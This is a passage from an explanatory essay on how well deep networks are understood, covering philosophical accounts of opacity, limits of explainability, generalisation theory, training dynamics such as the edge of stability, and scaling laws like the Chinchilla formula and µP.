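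The charge that claims of mystery are marketing has some force against executives. The Algorithmic Bridge, a blog about AI, quotes Amodei as guessing that "maybe" 3% of how networks work is understood, a figure that doesn't seem to measure anything. It also quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI as saying "we don't understand how neural networks work", and reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, strongly agrees. All three work for companies that sell AI, and the researchers also have a reason to stress the importance of an unsolved problem. But Ganguli (2026) also writes that "we hardly understand how it works" in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, which proposes a joint research programme for physics, neuroscience and AI and isn't selling a model. A company may also profit from an air of mystery and still be right that the algorithmic level is unknown.

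### Opacity and degrees of understanding

The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person, at a given time, if that person doesn't know everything about it that is relevant to what it can be used to establish. It is essentially opaque if the person could never know all of this, given the kind of creature they are. Frontier models are epistemically opaque to everyone today, but it is much harder to say whether they are essentially opaque.

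Size alone can make a system opaque, even when every part is simple. A bank might decide on loans with a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. If each path has three questions, the tree has eight possible endings and anyone can take in the whole chart, but with twenty questions on each path it has about a million endings. The bank can still read every question in the larger tree and work out how the data led to it, but nobody can take in the whole tree and say what it does in general. Any single refusal is still easy to explain, because the applicant's case passed through only twenty questions.

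Philosophers who study understanding mostly treat it as a matter of degree. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart brings together several of their accounts to examine whether networks help people understand things such as the weather, but the accounts also apply to understanding the networks themselves. Alison Hills's account requires a set of abilities, such as explaining the matter in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion about a similar but not identical case. Henk de Regt holds that a theory is intelligible to people who can draw inferences from it without exact calculation.

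An engineer who knows Kimi K3's architecture passes de Regt's test on some questions. Without running the model, she can infer that the full-attention layers will account for most of the attention computation on a very long text, and that the layers with a fixed-size table may lose some of the text's details. But she can infer almost nothing from the architecture about whether K3 will notice a chess trap five half-moves deep. Likewise, someone who knows only how networks A and B were designed fails Hills's test, because they cannot say what either would do with the inputs 2 and 0.

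Beisbart also requires an explanation to leave out irrelevant information. A printout of all K3's weights would fail this condition because it omits nothing. He sets aside the feeling of having understood, because people have had that feeling about explanations that explained very little. Engineers can easily get that feeling from building something.

If understanding comes in degrees, Guest and colleagues can reasonably call knowledge of a network's structure and task "understanding". They go too far only if they deny that anything beyond that is also knowledge of how the network works.

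### Whether a full explanation is possible at all

At the opposite extreme, some people hold that nobody could ever explain a large network. Cheng (2026) offers a proof by contradiction in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*. If someone could fully explain a language model, a set of human-readable rules would describe its behaviour on all inputs. Those rules would amount to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers built in the 1980s by interviewing specialists and writing down what they knew as if-then rules. But expert systems turned out to be much weaker than language models. Cheng concludes that no such set of rules exists, and that the valuable abilities are the ones that rules cannot capture.

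The history doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because it shows only the limits of rules that specialists could dictate and engineers could write down. Researchers might extract rules from a trained network that no specialist could have dictated, and there could be far more of them. The lack of a complete set of rules also wouldn't show which abilities can't be explained. For example, an account could explain a model's arithmetic and grammar but not some of its jokes.

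Cheng adds that a model could not explain itself, and cites Gödel's incompleteness theorem. That theorem is about which statements a formal system can prove. It doesn't prevent a program from containing a complete description of itself, and programmers have written programs that print their own source code. Cheng also mentions a related argument by Stephen Wolfram, which starts from computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if no shortcut gives its result faster than running every step, and Wolfram argues that a machine limited to understandable processes would lose the power of irreducible ones. But irreducibility rules out only quick prediction, not every kind of explanation, because the rules of such a process may be short and well known.

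*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) gives a more precise argument. Rao treats a model as a function *f* from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function *g* that approximates it. The Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*f*) is the length of the shortest program that computes *f*. Rao's central theorem is that if *K*(*g*) is smaller than *K*(*f*) by more than a fixed constant, then *g* and *f* differ on at least one input.

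To prove the theorem, suppose *g* agreed with *f* on every input. The short program for *g* would then also compute *f*, which contradicts the definition of *K*(*f*) as the length of the shortest program that computes *f*. The theorem is correct, but it follows almost directly from this definition and shows only that *g* and *f* differ on at least one input. With K3's vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵²⁰⁴ possible texts of a thousand tokens. An explanation that was wrong about just one of these texts, even a meaningless one, would satisfy the theorem.

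Rao has a stronger result for random functions, where a coin toss decides the answer to each input. The counting argument in the proof shows that, almost certainly, any explanation up to about 18% as long as the full table of answers is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao claims this for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, which cannot be right, because an explanation that stores 60% of the table and guesses "no" for the rest is wrong on only about 20%. The 18% range is still enough to confirm that a function without any pattern has no good short explanation.

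A trained network that generalises must have learned some regularity. With a random function, the answers to some inputs give no information about the rest, so training would not help with new ones. The result for random functions therefore doesn't apply to trained networks on the inputs where they are useful, though this doesn't guarantee that people can state the regularity in a form they can follow.

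Rao also finds that the explanation needed for a smooth function can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. An explanation that lists an answer for every combination of ten settings per input needs 100 entries for two inputs and 10¹⁰⁰ for a hundred. This is the worst case, and some smooth functions with many inputs, such as the sum of a hundred numbers, have very short explanations.

A deeper problem is that Rao takes Kolmogorov complexity to correspond to the least mental effort needed to understand a function, when a short program can be no help at all in understanding it. The training code for a chess network that learns only by playing against itself may run to a few thousand lines, including the rules of chess. If the developer fixes the starting random numbers and the order of the calculations, anyone who runs the code will get exactly the same weights. The code is therefore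 a complete and exact description of the network, and far shorter than the weights. A person could know every line of it and still not know how many moves ahead the network looks, or whether it looks ahead at all. Knowing how this network was built means knowing everything that determines what it does, but not the procedure it uses to choose moves.

### Whether an explanation that sometimes fails is useless

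Newton's mechanics gives wrong answers for objects moving close to the speed of light, but engineers use it every day because they know where it fails. An explanation of a network could be similarly useful if its errors were rare, harmless or confined to inputs people could recognise in advance.

How accurate an explanation must be depends on its use. Rao distinguishes the average error over the inputs a model is likely to meet from the worst error on any input. An explanation that is right 99.99% of the time would be excellent for a scientist who wants to know how a model usually translates a sentence. But if the model handled a billion requests a day, the explanation would be wrong for 100,000 of them, and the average error would be of little use in guarding against someone who looks for those cases in order to misuse the model.

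Explanations that cover only a small range of inputs are easier to find. Rao shows that the best explanation near one input is at least as good as an equally complex explanation of the whole model, and it can be much simpler. If the output barely changes near that input, a single number is enough. Cheng also accepts that partial explanations are useful, and thinks researchers should try to narrow the most dangerous blind spots instead of explaining everything. But a local explanation only covers inputs near the one it was made for. The bank's twenty answers, for example, fully explain why one loan was refused, but they don't show whether the tree treats applicants from another town unfairly.

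## How far mathematical theory explains why training works

Training adjusts a network until it fits its training examples, which a network could do perfectly by memorising them. But developers want it to generalise, which means doing well on inputs that were not in the training data. Large networks often generalise well even when they have more than enough weights to memorise all of those examples, and theorists have argued for a decade about why.

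### The random-label experiment

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) drew attention to the puzzle of why a network with far more weights than training examples can still classify new examples well. One of its networks was trained on 50,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection sorted into ten classes. The network had about 1.65 million weights, or 33 for every training photograph. After training, it correctly classified all the training photographs and 86% of new ones.

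They then gave every training photograph a random label, so that a cat might be labelled "ship", and trained the same network with the same settings. It again got every training label right, after only moderately longer training. On new photographs it scored 10%, the same as guessing.

Much of the theory at the time was meant to put an upper limit on the gap between training error and error on new data, based on how flexible a network was. Rademacher complexity, for example, measures how well a set of functions can fit random labels. These networks could fit random labels perfectly, so the resulting limit was too loose to rule out any error rate on new photographs. Both runs used the same architecture, size and learning rule, so no measure of those alone can explain why accuracy was 86% in one and 10% in the other.

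Developers also use techniques that discourage memorising, such as cropping the photographs at random and pulling the weights towards zero. In this experiment, these techniques raised the score on new photographs from 86% to 89%, so most of the generalisation happened without them.

### A soft preference for simple functions

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that none of this required a new theory. A model can represent very complicated functions and still favour simple ones when several functions fit the data equally well. Wilson calls this preference a soft inductive bias, and his main example is a polynomial.

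Suppose a model can draw any cubic curve, and training must fit the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) while keeping a penalty low. The penalty is 10 times the square of the coefficient of *x*, plus 100 times the square of the coefficient of *x*², plus 1,000 times the square of the coefficient of *x*³. The straight line *y* = *x* has a penalty of 10. The curve *y* = *x*³ − 3*x*² + 3*x* goes through the same points, but its penalty is 1,990. At *x* = 3, the line gives 3 and the curve gives 9. The curve with the lowest penalty is almost the same as the line, and gives 2.94. The model could also memorise three random points by using the higher terms, but when the points follow a simple pattern, training produces a curve that stays close to it.

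An old theorem makes the idea precise. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

Here *R*(*h*) is the average error of the function *h* on new data, the next term is its error on the *n* training examples, and Δ is the range of possible errors, which is 1 for a right-or-wrong task. *P*(*h*) is a weight we assign to each function before seeing the data. If we assign a weight of 2⁻ᴷ to a function that takes *K* bits to describe, ln(1/*P*) is about 0.69*K*, so functions with shorter descriptions get tighter guarantees.

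With 50,000 photographs and δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to 1,000 bits can do at most 8.3 percentage points worse on new photographs than on old ones. If we instead store its 1.65 million weights at 32 bits each, the limit is about 1,900 points, which is useless because the gap can't exceed 100. A network that has memorised random labels can't be compressed below about 166,000 bits, even for someone who already has the photographs, because each of the 50,000 labels carries 3.3 bits of information. The limit is then 107 points, so the theorem guarantees nothing, which is correct because random labels can't be predicted. Unlike Rademacher complexity, the theorem gives different limits for the compressible network and the one that memorised random labels.

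Real networks compress well enough for the resulting error bounds to be useful. Wilson cites a guarantee, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of weights misclassifies at most 16.6% of new CIFAR-10 photographs.

### Whether a guarantee is an explanation

The theorem shows that a network will generalise if it fits the data and compresses well, but not why training finds such a network. Wilson suggests that, of the weight settings that fit the training data, vastly more generalise than don't. He points to experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until a set fit the data, and got networks that generalised about as well as trained ones. If this holds generally, the learning rule needn't do anything special to find networks that generalise. But Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem more strongly biased towards simple functions. He also thinks some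 abilities remain poorly understood, such as networks' ability to learn useful internal descriptions of their inputs and language models' ability to pick up a task from examples in a prompt.

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, doubt that the compression guarantees explain much even where they are tight. Compressing a network involves rounding its weights, which causes mistakes on the training data that the original network doesn't make. Zhang and Louis found that these mistakes account for most of the bound. As the training set grew, the rounded network's training error rose towards its error on new data, while the bound's complexity term hardly changed. The bound is still valid, but it is close to the true error mainly because the rounded network is worse than the original.

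Zhang and Louis also tested measures that theorists compute from a trained network's weights. One of the best regarded, the path norm, fell from around 100,000 to around 0.1 when they changed the optimiser, although the network's error on new data stayed about the same. The probability that random weights would fit the training data was a more successful measure, and correctly ranked datasets by difficulty. But it can't reflect the choice of optimiser or anything the network learns about which features of its input matter.

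The guarantees for language models are looser. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) works through a typical case in which the loss on the training text is about 2 and the guarantee allows the loss on fresh tokens to be up to about 1.8 higher. A loss of 2 is equivalent to picking at random among seven tokens, and a loss of 3.8 to picking among 45. Picking among 45 is far better than picking from the full vocabulary of 50,000, but the gap measured in practice is tiny. The guarantee also covers only fresh next tokens after passages from the training text, not new documents. Earlier guarantees for whole documents required compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which ruined it. Encouragingly, the permitted gap shrinks as models grow, provided the amount of training text grows in proportion.

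*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) still treated the puzzle as a fundamental question. It proposes a measure that needs only the training data. The network predicts each block of labels after training on the earlier blocks, and the measure is the sum of these losses minus the final network's loss on the same labels. On CIFAR-10 and a harder version with 100 classes, the correlation between this measure and the generalisation error was above 0.9. Part of that correlation is built into the measure, because predicting a block before training on it is already a test on unseen data.

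### Learning the strongest pattern first

Simon and colleagues also think that networks are biased towards simple functions, but they want to know how training produces the bias. Their paper arguing for learning mechanics, published in April 2026 and revised in November, starts with networks simple enough to solve by hand.

A deep linear network has several layers, but each one only multiplies and adds. Such layers collapse into a single layer, so the network could never learn to detect when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Its training is still complicated, because the weights in different layers multiply each other. In the smallest case, the network has two weights, *a* and *b*, its output is *abx*, and the right answer is *sx*. The gradient for *a* is proportional to *b*, and the other way round, so two tiny weights change very slowly at first and speed up as they grow. If they start equal,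 their product *u* = *ab* follows

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u)$$

where *t* is the number of steps times the learning rate. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear*, solved this equation. They also showed that, for suitable data and starting weights, a much larger network splits into independent copies of it. Each copy describes one mode, a pattern in the inputs that goes with a pattern in the outputs, and *s* is the strength of the connection. In data about living things, the difference between plants and animals would be a strong mode, since it affects many properties at once, and the difference between two kinds of finch would be a weak one.

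Suppose there are two modes, of strengths 4 and 1, and both products start at 0.001.

| Time | Strong mode (target 4) | Weak mode (target 1) | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 17.0 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.75 | 0.06 |

The network learns the strong mode almost completely before it learns a twentieth of the weak one. A mode reaches half its target at time ln(*s*/*u*₀ − 1)/(2*s*), where *u*₀ is its starting value. This time is 1.04 for the strong mode and 3.45 for the weak one. The error falls steeply, slows down, and then falls steeply again, much as it sometimes does in real training.

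If the real patterns in a dataset are strong and the accidental ones are weak, training will learn the real ones first, which may partly explain why networks generalise. Saxe and colleagues found that their curves roughly matched those of a network with nonlinear units on the same task, but warned that the match probably depended on the problem.

### Networks that learn without changing their features

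A second simplification keeps the network's nonlinear response to its input but treats the effect of its weights as linear. If θ stands for all the weights and θ₀ for their starting values, the linearised network is

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

The gradient here measures how sensitive the output for input *x* is to each weight at the start of training. In the linearised network, these sensitivities stay fixed however far the weights move.

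A linearised network can't learn new features, which are the properties of an input that its units respond to, because training doesn't change how sensitive its output is to each parameter. For example, a single unit might output max(0, *x* − *c*), where training can adjust the threshold *c* from its starting value of 1. For an input of 0.7, a tiny change in *c* makes no difference to the output, so the sensitivity is zero. If the right threshold is 0.5, training can lower *c* to 0.5 in the ordinary network, which then outputs 0.2 for this input. The linearised network still outputs 0, whatever the value of *c*. In a linearised network with many units, training can change how much the output depends on each of the initial features, but it can't change the features themselves.

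If a network's features are assumed to be fixed, the mathematics reduces to linear regression, and theorists can calculate the network's average error on new data quite accurately. These calculations often overestimate the error of ordinary networks, because a network that can learn features needs fewer examples.

Some ordinary networks behave almost like linearised ones. Their weights barely move during training, so the output's sensitivity to each weight stays close to its starting value. Theorists call this the lazy regime, and they call training rich when the weights move enough to form new features. Multiplying the output by a constant can switch a network between the two, because with a larger constant the weights can move less and still change the output by the same amount. To raise the output by 3, the rest of the network has to change its result by 30 if the constant is 0.1, but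 by only 0.1 if the constant is 30.

Simon and colleagues illustrate this by training a network of 200 units to imitate a network of three. With the constant set to 30, the error fell although the weights hardly moved. When it was 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the directions that the three units responded to, which showed that the larger network had learned the smaller one's features.

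Similarly, training a very wide network is lazy if the output layer's starting weights are inversely proportional to the square root of the width, and rich if they are inversely proportional to the width. This result led to rules for transferring settings from small models to large ones, which are the theory's main practical success. There is some evidence that fine-tuning a language model is close to lazy.

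A frontier model learns new features and computes nonlinear functions. Deep linear networks also learn features, but they can compute only linear functions. Linearised networks can compute nonlinear functions, but only with fixed features. Theorists have solved special cases that have both properties, such as two-layer networks with random inputs, but they have no general solution.

### The edge of stability

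The learning rate sets a limit on how sharply curved a loss can be before training goes wrong. Let the loss be *L* = ½*kw*², where *k* is the curvature. The gradient is *kw*, so one step gives

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta k w = (1-\eta k)\,w$$

The weight approaches zero only if 1 − η*k* is between −1 and 1, which for positive *k* means *k* must be less than 2/η. Above that limit, each step overshoots by more than the last. The one-weight model with the loss (2*w* − 6)² has a curvature of 8, so its learning rate must be below 2/8, or 0.25. This is why training succeeded at 0.05 and failed at 0.3.

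Sharpness is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that sharpness usually rises during training until it reaches 2/η, where η is the learning rate, then stays at or just above that value. With a learning rate of 0.02 it hovers near 100, and with 0.01 near 200. On a simple bowl-shaped loss, training would start to fail at this point. In these networks, the loss jumps up and down from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods.

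The one-weight calculation shows how this is possible if *k* is also a weight that training can adjust. The gradient of ½*kw*² with respect to *k* is ½*w*², so training lowers the curvature whenever *w* is not zero. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20. If *k* is 21, each step multiplies *w* by −1.1 and the swings grow. But each step also lowers *k*, by 0.05 when *w* is 1 and by 0.45 when *w* is 3. Soon *k* falls below 20 and the swings die down. Simon and colleagues describe a general version of this argument that Damian and colleagues worked out in 2022. *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a simple function that behaves in the same way, with a rigorous analysis of why its sharpness ends up just below 2/η.

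This is probably the best example of what learning mechanics can do. The theory gives a specific number without any fitted parameters, and measurements agree with it. But it explains why sharpness stops rising, not why it rises in the first place, which theorists have proved only for deep linear networks. The original experiments also used the whole training set for every step, which developers almost never do. More recent work covers several other optimisers, but mostly still with the whole training set at each step. No one knows why steering training towards lower curvature sometimes improves generalisation, or why optimisers such as Muon, which Moonshot used for Kimi K3, work better than simpler ones.

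### Whether different networks end up alike

A theory of one network would be more useful if other networks were similar inside, and Simon and colleagues collect much evidence that they are. Researchers have found similar internal representations, the lists of numbers into which a network converts its inputs, in networks with different starting weights, architectures and training data. Representations in language models also resemble those in vision models, and the resemblance grows as the models get larger and better. In one case, two image generators with different architectures produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

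"Similar" is harder to define. Two networks can represent the same picture with lists of different lengths, so researchers usually compare which inputs each network places close together. Suppose network A puts two animals at 0 and 1 on a line, two vehicles at 10 and 11, and two trees at 100 and 101. Network B swaps the positions of the vehicles and trees. The networks are identical if we compare only each item's nearest neighbour, but they differ if we compare all the distances, because A places the animals closer to the vehicles and B places them closer to the trees.

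Simon and colleagues accept that this is a serious problem. They cite 2026 work by Gröger and colleagues, which found that the apparent convergence depends crucially on the measure, and they list which measure to use and which networks really converge among their open questions. The picture generators are stronger evidence in one respect, because comparing their outputs doesn't require choosing how to match up their internal numbers.

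### How much of this reaches a frontier model

Simon and colleagues write that theory plays little part in the daily practice of deep learning, and that developers found most of their training methods by trial and error. They expect that building the theory up to large language models will be "a heavy lift and take considerable time".

Critics in AI safety add that learning mechanics has mostly produced retrodictions, explanations of results that people already knew. The edge of stability, for example, surprised experimenters before theorists explained it. A retrodiction can still be good evidence for a theory, especially when it gives an exact number, but it is less useful to an engineer than a warning would have been. The rules for transferring settings are an exception. Critics reply that engineers could have found these rules by experiment or with simpler toy models. That may be true,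 but the calculation is still useful because it makes some expensive tests on full-sized models unnecessary.

Simon and colleagues answer that theories of small parts of the process can be useful long before a theory of the whole exists. They also point out that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop, and that theorists have only recently had so much to measure in large models.

A more basic criticism is that learning mechanics doesn't aim to find the algorithm that a particular network has learned. Simon and colleagues largely accept this. They compare their field to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and hope that a theory of training will explain how the mechanisms form. Theorists have begun to do this in a few cases. For networks trained on clock arithmetic, for example, they have derived some of the structure that training produces. But the critics seem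 right that even a mature learning mechanics would explain only part of deep learning.

Others think that theorists have been studying the wrong thing and need a theory of data. The no-free-lunch theorem partly supports this view. No learning method does better than any other when averaged over every possible way of labelling the inputs, so a method that works must depend on some structure in the data it is used on. The random-label experiment shows this more directly, since changing only the labels destroyed the network's ability to generalise.

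The same experiment shows why a theory of data wouldn't be enough. Zhang and colleagues trained a plain network, without the layers designed for images, on the same correctly labelled photographs. It had slightly more weights than the first network and also got every training photograph right, but it scored 52% on new photographs, compared with the first network's 86%. The data were identical, so the difference must come from the network and how it learns. Simon and colleagues conclude that both theories are necessary, and they include a theory of data in their own project.

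A theory of data could start from some known regularities. Word frequencies follow a similar curve in many languages, and both images and text are built up from smaller parts. But these facts are still far from enough to make the predictions such a theory would need to make. For example, researchers can guess that training on French will help a model more with Italian than with chess, but they can't calculate how much from the texts alone.

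## What scaling laws predict and what they leave out

Theorists can't yet calculate a large model's error from its data and training procedure. Developers instead estimate it by training a series of small models, fitting a curve to their errors and extending the curve to the size they want, without needing to know why the curve has its shape.

Astronomers also had an accurate power law before they could explain it. In 1619 Johannes Kepler published a rule that fitted every known planet: the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, and its year lasts 5.2^1.5, or about 11.9, Earth years. Kepler had no good explanation for the exponent 1.5. Isaac Newton derived it in 1687 from his law of gravitation, which, unlike Kepler's rule, also let astronomers calculate Jupiter's mass from the orbits of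 its moons. A derivation of a scaling law is more convincing if it too correctly predicts something besides the curve it was meant to explain.

### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who in 2022 trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights. They used the results to plan a larger model called Chinchilla. Their formula is

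$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*L* is the loss on new text, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the exponent α sets how fast that loss shrinks as the model grows. The third term, with *B* and β, is the corresponding loss from limited data.

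Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. After dropping five outliers, they found *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, α = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. For models with 7 billion and 70 billion weights, each trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, these constants give

$$L_{7\text{B}} = 1.817 + 0.182 + 0.075 = 2.07$$

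$$L_{70\text{B}} = 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 = 1.97$$

Making the model ten times as large lowers its loss by 0.10, from the equivalent of picking at random among about eight tokens to picking among about seven. Making it infinitely large would lower the loss by only another 0.08, so the developer also needs more training text to lower it much further.

Developers use the formula to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data. With the refitted constants, the formula gives a best ratio of about 20 training tokens per weight, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla. Their own constants gave about 70 because the program that fitted the formula had stopped too early. The original value of *E*, 1.69, also differs from the refitted value by 0.12, which is more than the whole predicted gain from increasing a model from 7 billion to 70 billion weights. A fitting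 error can therefore matter most when developers extend the curve far beyond their measurements.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that Chinchilla's practical advice holds under various changes to the analysis. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) say that the formula itself lacks strong theoretical support, and they fitted losses more accurately with a small neural network. *Skaling* (2026) changes how size and data interact in the formula. When fitted to a full grid of training runs, the two versions had similar errors on the most distant predictions, 2.32 for the new one and 2.46 for Chinchilla's. With a restricted set of runs, the new version's error was 1.57 and Chinchilla's was 9.82.

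Scaling exponents vary between experiments, unlike the exponent in Kepler's third law, which is the same for every planet. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) also warns against treating these "laws" like physical laws, which have centuries of precise measurements behind them.

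### Choosing a large model's settings from small ones

A scaling law is useful only if the developer trains the large model as effectively as the small ones. The best learning rate usually changes with size, and trying many learning rates on a frontier model would cost too much. Maximal update parameterisation, or µP, is a set of rules that keeps the best learning rate roughly constant as a network gets wider, so developers can find it in a small network and use it in a wider one.

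Suppose a unit's inputs are all 1, and a training step raises each of its weights by 0.01. The unit's sum rises by 2.56 if it has 256 inputs and by 20.48 if it has 2,048, so a learning rate that suited the narrow network may be much too high for the wide one. µP divides the learning rate for these weights by eight, which brings the change back to 2.56. It also makes the random starting weights smaller.

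These rules come from the theory of very wide networks. Simon and colleagues compare the approach to the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for an infinite number of particles but can apply to an ordinary container of gas. If training approaches a limit as networks get wider, two wide networks should behave much like that limit, and so like each other.

Mixtures of experts complicate this, because developers enlarge them by adding experts as well as by widening the layers. In *Let's Scale Step by Step*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) did both together while keeping the number of experts per token fixed. They argue that the same rules should apply, since adding experts alone doesn't change the number of inputs to each one. They tested nine learning rates on models of 0.6, 2.2, 8 and 30.7 billion weights. The same learning rate was best for all four with µP, but the best rate shifted as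 the models grew without it.

µP doesn't show how the learning rate should change when training lasts longer. For this, Kim and colleagues found the best rates at several points in five short runs of small models, fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales and extended it to 10 trillion tokens. They then trained a model with 155 billion weights, using about 98 times as much compute as the five runs together. The training was stable, which shows that the predicted rate worked but not that it was the best. Their method is part Newton and part Kepler: a theory covers the width, and a fitted line covers the length of training. They kept the number of layers fixed because transfer between networks of different depth is unreliable.

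### Learning the commonest skills first

The oldest of the main explanations for scaling laws is that some things are more worth learning than others. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, assume that a model learns separate skills, such as continuing a numbered list, in order of how often they help. They suppose that the share of tokens requiring the *k*-th most common skill is proportional to 1/*k*^(α+1). Once the model has learned *n* skills, its avoidable loss comes from the rest:

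$$\sum_{k>n} \frac{1}{k^{\alpha+1}} \approx \frac{1}{\alpha\, n^{\alpha}}$$

If each skill takes up the same number of weights, a model ten times as large learns ten times as many skills, and its avoidable loss shrinks by a factor of 10^α. This reproduces the size term in the Chinchilla formula.

The theory also predicts the data exponent from the size exponent, α. If a model must see a skill used a certain number of times to learn it, rare skills require much more text, and the data exponent should be α/(α+1). The refitted α of 0.348 gives a predicted data exponent of 0.26. Besiroglu and colleagues measured 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02, so their refit is evidence against this version of the theory. Michaud and colleagues had only the original constants, which matched the prediction better, and they considered the published exponents too messy to settle the question.

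They also looked for the skills directly by grouping 10,000 tokens by which weights each would change in training. Under the theory, the group sizes should have fallen with a slope of −1.08 on logarithmic scales. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result fits the theory but would also fit many other theories. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the theory treats skills as independent. Long multiplication, for example, depends on addition, so frequency alone can't determine the order of learning.

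*A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) starts from the data's spectrum, a list of how much the data vary in each independent direction, from most to least. Photographs of faces, for example, vary a lot in brightness and little in the shape of an earlobe. In natural data, these amounts of variation often fall as a power law. If each additional feature lets a model capture one more direction, the variation it misses also falls as a power law, and so does its error.

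This theory predicts that scaling will eventually stop reducing the error. If the data have only a million directions, the error should level off once the model has more than a million features or training examples. Language models had shown no such plateau by 2022, and nobody had measured the number of directions in natural text, so nobody could use the theory to predict when one would appear. The theory also assumes random, fixed features, whereas real networks learn theirs.

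### Exponents from the statistics of text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) calculates the data exponent from two measurable properties of text. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them. At a distance of *n* tokens, the correlation is proportional to 1/*n*^β, where β is not the exponent of the same name in the Chinchilla formula. The second is how much the preceding text helps to predict the next token. Given *n* preceding tokens, the remaining avoidable uncertainty about the next one is proportional to 1/*n*^γ.

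A model can only learn a correlation that stands out from chance. In a training set of *P* tokens, chance correlations have a size of about 1/√*P*, so the most distant useful token is where 1/*n*^β equals 1/√*P*. That gives *n* = *P*^(1/(2β)). Putting this distance into the second rule gives an avoidable loss proportional to

$$P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. Ten times as much text should let the model use context about 3.7 times as long and cut its avoidable loss by about 35%. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Both predictions were consistent with the measured learning curves over most of the range tested.

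The theory also predicts that the learning curves for predicting from one earlier token, two earlier tokens and so on will coincide when rescaled using β and γ, and they did. This is stronger evidence than another power law would be. But Cagnetta and colleagues had to estimate γ from trained models, because direct counts are impractical for long contexts. Their models also used only a few tens of tokens of context, far fewer than a frontier model can use.

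*Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derives how the error falls with width in a much simpler model that predicts each token from the previous one. The derivation relies on a few words being very common and most being rare, and the predicted curves closely matched experiments on real text.

### Power laws without power laws in the data

All these theories trace the scaling law to a power law in the data, but Barkeshli and colleagues showed that the data don't need to contain one. They made a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, with no power laws in it, and generated sequences by moving at random from point to point. The losses of small transformers trained to predict the next point still followed power laws. A smooth scaling curve is therefore weak evidence that the data contain a power law.

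Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the main cause is softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. To become nearly certain of an answer, the network must push its scores far apart. Let *s* be their spread. In the theory the remaining loss is proportional to 1/*s*, because some inputs always lie close to the border between two answers. Training increases *s* in proportion to the slope of the loss, so

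$$\frac{ds}{dt} \propto \frac{1}{s^2}, \qquad s \propto t^{1/3}, \qquad \text{loss} \propto t^{-1/3}$$

Halving this part of the loss therefore takes eight times as much training. When every training step uses new text, the data exponent should also be about one third, whatever the text is. The two Chinchilla fits gave values of 0.28 and 0.37 for this exponent.

This theory has passed a test on a quantity other than the loss. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, examined Pythia, a family of open research models. Late in training, the scores in some attention units grew with an exponent close to one third, but the scores for the next token didn't, which suggests that the slowdown in training comes from attention.

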